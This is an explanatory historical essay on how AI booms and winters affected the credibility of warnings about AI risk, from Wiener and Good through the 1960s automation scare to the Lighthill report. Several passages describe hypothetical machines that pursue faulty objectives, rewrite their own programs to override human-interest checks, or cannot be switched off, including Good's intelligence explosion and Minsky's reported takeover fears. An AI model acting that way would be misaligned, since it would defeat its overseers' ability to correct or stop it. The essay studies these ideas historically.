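# How AI hype cycles raised and lowered the credibility of risk warnings

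## Booms, winters and what makes a warning credible

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and its reputation has risen and fallen ever since. Researchers promised a great deal, and governments and companies funded them, then withdrew the money when the results fell short. Each time, a new technique later revived the promises. From the late 1940s, a few mathematicians and engineers also warned that sufficiently capable machines could escape human control. Philosophers, computer scientists and eventually the heads of AI companies have since repeated the warning, and some have added that the result could be human extinction.

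A risk warning here means a public claim that advanced AI could do grave harm, up to loss of human control or extinction. Its credibility is how far experts, funders, governments and the public treat it as worth acting on. Credibility does not always match truth. People may ignore a sound warning for decades, or listen to a bad one because newspapers are covering robots heavily.

### Booms and winters

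During an AI boom, money, attention and expectations for AI rise fast. During an AI winter, funding and trust in AI fall after expectations fail. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" for a 1984 conference panel, modeling it on "nuclear winter".

Both terms depend on a third, hype, which means public claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that exceed what it can do at the time. A claim can be hype even if the technology later does what was claimed. In the late 1950s the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Their forecast was hype when they made it, even though IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

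The conventional dates run as follows.

| Period | Conventional dates | Usual account |
|---|---|---|
| First boom | mid-1950s to early 1970s | Programs prove theorems and play board games; the US military pays for much of the research |
| First winter | about 1974 to 1980 | Funders in the United States and Britain cut back after forecasts fail |
| Second boom | about 1980 to 1987 | Companies buy "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' knowledge as rules |
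| Second winter | from about 1987, into the 1990s or 2000s | The market for specialised AI computers collapses; expert systems prove costly to maintain |
| Third boom | from about 2012, continuing in 2026 | Neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data, overtake hand-written rules |

Historians dispute nearly every part of this chronology. Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) takes its three booms from the Japanese AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo and dates the start of the second winter's thaw to 1997, more than a decade before the third boom. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos's doctoral thesis in the sociology of technology, notes that some writers count an earlier winter in 1966, after an official American report on the failure of machine translation. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh denies that there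 was a winter in the 1970s, since the research community kept growing, and dates the real one from the end of the 1980s boom.

Accounts of the second winter also have gaps. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) combined 16 published charts of AI's ups and downs on one scale, setting each chart's highest point at +10 and its lowest at −10. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as cold. Yet research boomed in those years on the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that software could reason about them, and none of the 16 charts mentions it. The scale is based on these charts rather than on funding or headcount, so it measures how the field remembers itself. It is good evidence that this memory can leave out work done during a winter.

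Galanos goes further and objects to the winter metaphor itself. AI is a bundle of techniques, and work on some of them continues even when trust in the label is low; otherwise there would have been nothing to revive. The metaphor also implies that winters recur, as seasons do, and Galanos thinks predicting the next one can help cause it.

These are good objections to using winters as a history of AI research, but they are weaker objections to using them as a history of its reputation. A few large laboratories can lose their grants, and journalists can dismiss AI as a fad, in a year when more people than ever are working on it. Someone trying to get a hearing for a warning about intelligent machines has to contend with the press's view of the field.

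### The hype cycle, and what is wrong with it

The best-known picture of how hype behaves is the "hype cycle" chart. Gartner, an American technology consultancy, has published these charts since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first. They plot expectations over time. A new technology starts at a trigger, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a gentler "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Fenn had *The Pilgrim's Progress* in mind when she named the stages.

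The line combines two curves. One is bell-shaped and stands for excitement, which spreads from person to person, overshoots and collapses. The other is the S-curve that engineers use for the maturity of a technology: slow progress at first, then fast, then a levelling-off as the technique nears its limits. Write H(t) for excitement at time t and M(t) for maturity, and the chart is roughly their sum:

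E(t) = H(t) + M(t)

Early on, M is close to zero, so expectations are almost all excitement. The trough comes when H has faded and M has barely started to rise. After that, the line follows M up to its ceiling. The recovery appears only because the modeller assumes that the technology matures. If it never does, M stays flat, and the line falls from its peak and stays down.

Researchers who look for this curve often fail to find it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for it and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. In 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence from excitement to despondency to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, calls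 the empirical evidence mixed, though in its preliminary runs feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress does make expectations overshoot. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and found "an unusual event" that departed from the usual patterns, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). Five months is too short to show whether a trough came later.

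Disillusionment is also hard to measure because it has no unit. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement, after negotiating with colleagues, and buyers and investors then react to the placement.

The hype cycle also isn't really a cycle. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, point out that economic cycles go up and down repeatedly, whereas Fenn's curve goes up, down and up again, then levels off. AI has had at least two more booms than that allows. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen answer that AI was never one technology, so its history is many overlapping curves, and some techniques have gone through the curve more than once. Their example is software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. A 1996 survey warned that firms which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Within three years its author had co-written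 an article conceding that the assumptions had been too high. By late 2024 the head of Microsoft was predicting that agents would absorb most business software. The answer is reasonable, but enough overlapping curves can fit any history, so the model no longer rules anything out.

The hype cycle model still supports the modest claims that expectations can overshoot and then undershoot, and that a trough is poor evidence that a technology is finished. The model does not show that a particular boom must end, or when.

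### What a warning is made of

Most warnings about AI contain a conditional claim, about what would happen if machines of a certain ability were built, and a timing claim, about when such machines will arrive. The people who give these warnings nearly always have interests, such as a grant to win, a company to finance, a book to sell or a rival to embarrass, and sceptics have interests too.

Suppose an engineer whose firm repairs dams tells a village that the dam above it will break if the water passes a certain mark, and that the water will pass the mark this spring. The spring is dry and the water never reaches the mark, so the dam isn't tested. By summer the villagers are saying that the dam is sound and that the engineer was after a contract, though the engineer wanted the contract just as much before the dry spring.

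A little arithmetic shows what the villagers should have changed their minds about. The chance of a disaster this year is the chance that the water reaches the mark multiplied by the chance that the wall breaks if it does:

P(disaster) = P(water reaches mark) × P(wall breaks, given that it does)

Say the engineer put the first at one in two and the second at one in five, for an overall risk of one in ten. After several dry years the village might sensibly cut the first figure to one in ten, which lowers the overall risk to one in fifty and gives less reason to hurry. The second figure, about the wall, is still one in five and will be the same in the next wet year.

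The villagers have some reason to doubt the engineer, though. They can't inspect the wall, so they took the one-in-five estimate on the engineer's word, and someone careless about rainfall may be careless about concrete. How much a missed date should count against the rest of a warning depends on whether both judgements rest on the same knowledge. If both figures came from the same bad survey, the village should doubt both, but if the engineer guessed the rainfall and spent years measuring the wall, the dry spring hardly matters. In practice, audiences seldom make this distinction, and repeated misses produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to later warnings because earlier ones proved false.

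People can also make the opposite mistake. If the water rises on schedule, the villagers will trust the engineer more and so put more faith in the one-in-five estimate, although a full reservoir is not evidence about the strength of the wall. AI warnings are open to both errors. For most of the field's history, anybody could check the date, but nobody could directly check the conditional claim because the machines it described did not exist.

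### Promises and threats

People who make promises and people who raise alarms often want similar things from the same audience. Garvey argues that in AI, promises and alarms have served much the same purpose. He draws on linguists who define a promise as an act of speech that commits the speaker to a future course of action. A researcher can raise money now by promising a machine that does not exist yet. When too many promises fail, funders stop accepting them and the field loses what Garvey calls the ability to make promises, but it can still make threats. His main case is the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who helped revive American funding in the early 1980s by presenting a Japanese AI project as a danger to the United States.

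Calling Feigenbaum's warning about Japan a promise stretches the word, because a promise binds the person who makes it and he had no control over what Japan would do. The comparison is more convincing when applied to the effects. Someone who says "this machine will make us rich" or "this machine will make our rivals rich" is asking the listener to believe in the machine and spend money before anyone can see it. Gartner's chart can also be used both to warn buyers and to encourage them. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that it started as a caution to buyers, but also that the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late.

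Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than the field could deliver, but many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funds. The sample is too small to establish how common this is across the field, but the admissions are probably truthful because they reflect badly on the people who made them.

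The argument may also apply to some warnings of catastrophe, since anyone who calls a machine dangerous is also calling it powerful. But these warnings can lead to different requests. Feigenbaum warned about a rival getting AI first, and his remedy was to build more of it. A warning that nobody could control the machine may lead to a request for safety research money or for a halt, and a halt would be an odd request from someone trying to sell the product. Judging whether a given warning worked as advertising requires looking at who gave it, what they asked for and who paid. Even if it did, the conditional claim has to be judged on its own evidence.

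### Signs that people believed a warning

Credibility leaves traces, and four of them are worth looking for in every period.

- Endorsement by experts. Do people who build AI repeat the warning under their own names, or only people outside the field? A famous physicist brings attention but no special knowledge of the machines.
- Survey answers, from researchers and from the public. They reach past the handful of people who write books and sign letters. Surveys are sparse for the early decades, and the answers depend on the wording and on who bothers to reply.
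- Money and institutions: grants, university posts, research institutes, safety teams inside companies. These cost something, which makes them better evidence than applause. They also lag, since an institute founded in a boom can outlive it.
- Government action, which runs from a mention in a report, through hearings and research programmes, to binding law. The early steps are cheap.

A warning can reach government while much of the field ignores it. In October 2016, public bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States each published a report calling for scrutiny of AI, including the chance that it could get out of control. Galanos found that all three had consulted AI specialists very little and that prominent commentators without much expertise in AI had visibly influenced the reports.

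The simplest hypothesis about this history is that warnings gain and lose credibility with the standing of the field. People will fear a machine that outthinks them only if they believe someone could build it, which is easy to believe in a boom and seems faintly ridiculous in a winter. If the hypothesis is right, all four signs should strengthen in the booms and weaken in the winters, whatever the quality of the arguments. A warning that gained serious backers while AI was out of favour would count against it, as would a boom that made people more suspicious of those who raised the alarm. The hypothesis also doesn't cover critics who warn during a boom that the machines will not work, since their credibility should be highest when the field is in decline.

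## 1948 to 1966: Wiener, Good and the first boom

The first prominent person to warn about intelligent machines was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1948, several years before AI had a name, he published *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. *The New York Times* then asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. He wrote two drafts in 1949 and the newspaper printed neither, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, part of a project that collects old panics about technology. In the second draft, Wiener argued that machines would do what people asked for, even if people should have asked for something else. He also expected factories without workers and mass unemployment.

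Businessmen took Wiener seriously. Time's *Come the Revolution*, written a couple of years after the book came out, described him as a prophet whose audience was "hardheaded businessmen", and reported that at a management society's dinner he gave his "standard warning" about automatic factories arriving too fast. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a later essay on his forecasts, recounts that he expected a slump that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke", but could not get union leaders to see the urgency.

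The British mathematician Alan Turing went further in 1951. He thought that machines, once they could think at all, would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. Both men became worried without an AI boom, and Wiener also found an audience without one, though the new electronic computers were already getting plenty of attention.

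### What the founders promised

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of the Carnegie Institute of Technology made the boom's best-known promises. Simon presented them in a 1957 talk to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members had close ties to the military, and the two men published them in 1958. Besides a computer chess champion, they predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also wrote that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

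Newell and Simon had already built a working program, the Logic Theory Program, with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation in 1956. It found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and at least one of the proofs was shorter than the original.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal, calling the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing", as Garvey recounts. Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to speak. They wanted "some intellectual leaders in our society" to attend to developments they judged only a decade away.

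People who raise alarms use the same defence, that someone who sees a great change coming ought to say so early. It is a fair reason to speak up, but it doesn't answer Bellman's complaint. A program that proves known theorems in logic is weak evidence for predictions about chess, music and psychology, and weaker evidence that they would come true by 1967. Readers had to accept the ten-year timescale on the strength of the authors' reputations, which would suffer if it proved wrong.

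Garvey credits these statements with attracting attention and money from ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, which funded the AI pioneers for the next decade. The statements may well have helped, but the United States had created ARPA out of alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and some of the money would probably have come anyway.

Later writers have made the period's hype sound worse than it was. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, traced many forecasts to their original sources. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but finds that the famous lines are often quoted without their context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that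 depend on meeting others face to face. That year the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. On that estimate, Licklider guessed that people and computers would have 15 years to work as partners, but he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

In October 1964, with three years left on his forecast, Simon told *Fortune* magazine that he stood by it. The same article, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), reported that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice.

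### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Wiener gave his fullest warning in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* published a version in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began by disputing the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He wrote that people who believe this also tend to believe they can always step in and change what the machine is doing.

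His evidence against it was a machine that played checkers. A simple game-playing program gives every possible move a score, by adding up features of the position that the move leads to:

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

The programmer chooses the features and fixes the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the program picks the move with the highest score. Such a program plays rigidly, and an opponent can learn to trick it. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. The programmer still chose the features but could not foresee the tactics or even the weights.

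Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long that would take. If a machine acts in seconds and its makers need months to work out what it is doing, their criticism will come too late to prevent damage. An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient can't stand up because he no longer senses where his limbs are.

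The last step concerns the machine's purpose. When people cannot interfere in time, Wiener wrote, they must make certain that this purpose is the one "which we really desire". His main example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, so its programmers would have to use a war game with rules for what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener also gave an everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

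None of these steps requires a machine smarter than people or a predicted date. Wiener thought the brain was far better than any machine at the higher kinds of reasoning, and he expected it to keep an advantage at some level for a long time. He reported that some of his friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to give a forecast of his own. The core of his warning is therefore almost purely conditional. If people give a fast machine an irreversible task and a faulty measure of success, they will get what they measured rather than what they wanted.

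The article is weaker where Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of duller Roman masters. He argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that the takeover imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler came nearer as machines improved. But Greek slaves had wishes of their own before Romans bought them, and Wiener gave little reason to think that machines would have any. His other examples do not depend on machines having such wishes.

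### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the leading checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main passages.

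Samuel's argument that machines have no will answers the comparison with slaves well, but it doesn't answer the war game, in which the machine has no will either. The generals give the machine an aim, it works out subsidiary aims by rule, and one of those is to give up the country. Samuel's account of how a machine gets its intentions fairly describes how Wiener's disaster would happen. Samuel's remark about genies fails for the same reason, since Wiener used stories in which magic carries out wishes literally.

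Four years later Samuel explained to Burck why the checkers program now beat him consistently. It used no information or technique beyond human reach, he said, but it had perfect memory and could carry out in a few seconds a dull, detailed analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to make the machine seem less impressive. But Wiener's whole case rested on that difference in speed, which leaves people unable to check the machine's analysis as fast as the machine produces it.

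Samuel had a better argument, which Burck also reports. To build a cleverer machine, people must first understand intelligence better, and the better they understand it, the better they can control what they build. If so, nobody can build a very capable machine without also knowing how to control it. This was a real disagreement with Wiener, who thought that learning lets a machine's performance exceed its makers' understanding. Samuel's own checkers program fits his argument poorly. One routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and another improved how the program judged positions. Samuel had to understand learning to write them, but he did not have to understand checkers as well as the program eventually played it. With neural networks, the gap between performance and understanding that Wiener feared has grown much wider.

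Samuel admitted one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported this by citing other people's estimate that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. At those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each give a total of roughly $10 billion, which shows that sceptics could also be careless with numbers.

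Samuel's employer sold computers and had an obvious interest in keeping customers calm. That is a reason to read his arguments closely, but not to dismiss them. Newspapers covered both men, and Wiener was well known enough for the poet Felicia Lamport to joke in 1961 that the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners".

He also won some professional support. In November 1962 the engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler took up his warning in *Science* (excerpted in History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship*). They did not want mechanised systems to make decisions affecting people without a human being in between. To show how fast things were moving, they cited the president of a machine accountants' association, who had said that machines would soon make 80 to 90 percent of executive decisions in American industry. This hype made their warning sound more urgent.

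Burck thought Johnson and Kobler's case was one-sided and based on supposition, though he granted that only fools would ignore it. He argued that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people would heed them, but many warnings have gone unheeded.

The war game was probably persuasive in large part because people feared the bomb. Hong (2004) points out in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that bombers gave a president two or three hours to change his mind, whereas a missile left only minutes for the decision and could not be recalled. In Pomona, California, missile tests made automatic garage doors open, and residents wondered whether opening their garages might launch a missile. People with such fears could find Wiener plausible without believing Simon's forecasts.

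### How Wiener was remembered

In February 1964, soon after receiving the National Medal of Science, Wiener gave an interview to *U.S. News & World Report*. His answers were calmer than the headline, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said machines would not learn more than people for a long time, "if ever", and that robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". The danger he saw was intellectual laziness, and he thought people used computers intelligently in about one case in ten. On nuclear war, he repeated the point he had made in 1960 and added that the military needed systems to show what would happen if it pushed the button and when not to push it.

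Wiener made one technical forecast the month before he died. He had a hunch that substances similar to genes would serve as computer memory within about a decade, but they did not.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented briefly on a Wiener paper that he dated to 1952. He described Wiener as complacent at that time, because Wiener believed that computers would never be as compact as the brain and would therefore stay severely limited. Samuel wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

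If Samuel is right about the cause, Wiener's alarm depended on what he thought computers could do. He was calm while he thought their abilities were very limited, and became worried after seeing them learn, partly through Samuel's own program. But the change was smaller than Samuel suggested. Wiener was already giving businessmen his standard warning before 1952. In the 1952 paper he attributed the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had a will of their own, and he was still saying much the same in 1964. He also told a news magazine that robot conquest was science fiction, which makes "paranoid" an odd description of him.

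### Good's explosion

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he argued that once people build a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one. At that point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", people will hand all the problems of science to machines, and nobody will need to work. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

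In 1962 Good explained why he thought this might be close. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the level of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would mainly take more money, and getting to a baby Newton only slightly more. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The argument assumes that the longer something took to evolve, the harder it is to engineer, which Good had no way of knowing.

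In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are and could build an even better designer. Good now called the result an "intelligence explosion".

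The word "clearly" is doubtful, because Good's definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do but leaves open how much better each new design will be. Whether there is an explosion depends on the size of those gains. Suppose each machine designs a successor 50 percent more able than itself. After ten rounds, the latest machine is about 58 times as able as the first. Now suppose the gain halves each round, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, as the easy improvements run out. Ability then never reaches two and a half times the starting level, however many rounds follow.

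Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later readers usually take the paper as a warning, and James Barrat notes in a book extract published by Gizmodo that people who quote Good almost always leave this sentence out. Good did attach a condition to his hopes, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he still wanted it built soon. A funder could have concluded from the paper either that the machine might escape control or that humanity needed it quickly.

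Good gave dates as well, which Muehlhauser's 2016 study collects.

| Said in | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | The explosion | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

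The entries are for slightly different things, and the third is vaguer than the second but doesn't contradict it. Good also wrote the third earlier than its date suggests, since flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces his note that he finished the first draft in April 1963. His forecast did slip between the first row and the last, with the middle of his range moving from 1979 to 1994. He put the machine 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

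Good was a more careful forecaster than most. He gave ranges and revised them, and in 1959 he estimated the odds that the machine would arrive within a century. He was still wrong, since even the latest year in the range he gave in 1970 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. The missed dates are evidence that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are little evidence of what such a machine could do once it existed. The British AI researcher Donald Michie was still drawing on the paper in 1972.

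### The cybernation scare

The warning that the American government responded to in these years was about jobs. The combination of computers with automatic machinery was then called "cybernation." According to Hong, American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Garvey reports that the Department of Labor listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963, and argues that the AI pioneers' promises contributed directly to the fear of automation.

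On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on cybernation, nuclear weapons and civil rights. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden, but none of the leading AI researchers.

The committee argued that machines could soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people depend on wages to buy goods, and those wages would disappear as machines took over. The country would then have plenty of goods and a permanent class of people who could not afford them. The committee proposed giving people a right to an income that did not depend on having a job.

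The committee noted that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the 1960s, and thought the true number of people without work was over 8 million, twice the official one. It counted 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, of which private industry had created only about 200,000 by its own efforts. It predicted that radical measures would become unavoidable "in the very near future" and that without them the nation faced unprecedented disorder.

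The White House answered politely and promised "thoughtful consideration". Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had already asked Congress for a national commission on automation on 9 March, nearly two weeks before the memorandum was sent. Garvey's account can give the impression that the memorandum led to the commission, because in it the committee petitions Johnson and he launches the commission later that year. The committee knew about such plans, and in its covering letter it called them bound to fall short. Officials were already worried about automation, and the memorandum reflected a concern shared well beyond its signatories.

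*Life* magazine called the signatories "far-out thinkers" that year, and Burck dismissed them in *Fortune* as one of several noisy "offbeat groups". He predicted that the computer would go down in history for keeping the American economy growing.

Unemployment figures soon supported Burck's view. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment was down to about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August 1964, and to 3.8 percent when the commission reported in February 1966. A reviewer of the report in The New York Review of Books wrote that the economy was already booming in 1964 and that the commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

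Garvey argues instead that the fear faded in the late 1960s because people realised that the AI pioneers could not keep their promises. That may explain some of the later loss of interest, but the employment figures explain the timing better. In February 1966, Simon's ten years were not yet up and ARPA was still funding AI. Warnings about cybernation lost credibility because people had jobs, while AI, which was supposed to take those jobs, was still in favour. A warning can therefore lose credibility in the middle of an AI boom.

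Wiener's reputation suffered along with theirs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* calls his predictions naive in hindsight, since unemployment in later decades never came near the level of the 1930s. One reader commented that events had not refuted him, because he had said that the average person would have nothing worth selling once machines could do the brain's ordinary work, and they could not yet do it. The objection is sound for that conditional claim, but Wiener had also lobbied union leaders as if the matter were urgent. In 1981 Samuel judged Wiener's fears about "automation" together, although the word covered both lost jobs and war machines with the wrong goal, and only the fear about jobs had been even roughly tested.

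## 1966 to 1979: broken forecasts and warnings from inside the field

Simon and Newell's ten years ended in 1967 with no computer close to the world chess title. By then machine translation, a branch of AI, had already lost the generous funding it once received from the American government. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel whose sponsors included the Defense Department and the CIA, concluded that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then stopped funding translation projects altogether, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

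Donald Michie ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, the main British centre for AI. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that the translation projects had gone wrong because they were based on the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. He borrowed a pair of sentences from the American researcher Terry Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one case because "they feared violence" and in the other because "they advocated revolution". A French translator has to decide whether "they" means the men or the women, since French has a different word for each. Deciding requires some knowledge of councilmen and revolutions, which neither grammar nor a bigger dictionary provides.

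The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field's methods in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. AI researchers hardly answered him at the time. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor, but after reading it he judged that Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Neural networks fell out of favour after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple versions of them had severe limits. The large American laboratories worked mainly on programs that manipulate symbols by rules instead, and the Pentagon continued to pay for that work.

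### A robot in *Life*

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach described watching the robot push a ramp up to a platform, roll up the ramp and knock a block off. He quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the quotation, the machine would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Other researchers told Darrach that the dates might be wishful, and many suggested 15 years.

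The article then turned to the danger. Businesses and governments already depended on computers, and Darrach expected them to hand over more decisions, including economic and military ones, because machines would decide faster and more cheaply. People could program a machine to check its decisions against human interests, but a machine able to write its own programs could write one that overrode the check, without malice. It might then design a better machine, as Good had argued in 1965, and Minsky feared that this spiral "could get out of control". He told Darrach that people could not simply switch the machine off, because the country would depend on it and the Russians were only about three years behind. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky added that he had repeatedly warned the people in the Pentagon who were funding most of the research.

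Wiener had worried that nobody would know when to use the off switch. The argument in *Life* is that people might know when to switch a machine off and still not dare to, because a rival would keep its own running.

Minsky denied the forecast when he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. He later told an interviewer that Darrach had made up the quotation, and that he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". The earliest similar remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser found is from 1977, although McCarthy was already giving a range of five to five hundred years in 1972. Bertram Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, said the team had been changing computers during Darrach's visits and had never shown him the robot working. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a suitably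 equipped Shakey could explore the moon alone for months. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

The article has so many errors that Minsky's denial of the dates is easy to believe. He was certainly an optimist, and in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but a generation is much longer than eight years. It is less clear whether he also disowned the remarks about pets and the Pentagon, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking if anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The article is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but better evidence of how the idea of a machine takeover reached a mass audience, along with a forecast that would expire in 1978.

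### The Lighthill report

Britain's AI researchers depended heavily on the Science Research Council, which funded university science. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, and Lighthill agreed to survey the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found an estimate of his expenses for 39 full days at £12.60 a day. The report is dated July 1972, and the council published it with replies in 1973.

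In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the field's work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs that read printed characters or infer the structure of chemicals. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He found clear aims and some respectable results in both, though less than researchers had hoped for. Category B, the "bridge" between them, was building robots and programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a table covered with blocks. He found progress there even more discouraging, and without a sound case for this bridge he saw little reason to treat AI as a single field.

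His main technical complaint was about the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program has to choose among b possible actions at each step and plan d steps ahead. The number of sequences it has to consider is

N = bᵈ

With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 possible sequences two steps ahead, 810,000 four steps ahead and 729 million six steps ahead. A computer that is 30 times faster can look only one step further. Methods that solve a puzzle on a small board can therefore fail on a larger one, and faster computers help very little.

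Researchers' one good remedy was to give the program enough knowledge of its subject to avoid most of the search. Michie's example was DENDRAL, a program by Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that identified organic compounds. For one compound, chemists could draw 11,428,365 possible structures. The program used chemical theory and data from one instrument to reduce these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one. But this knowledge was about molecules and did not help with chess or the front stairs.

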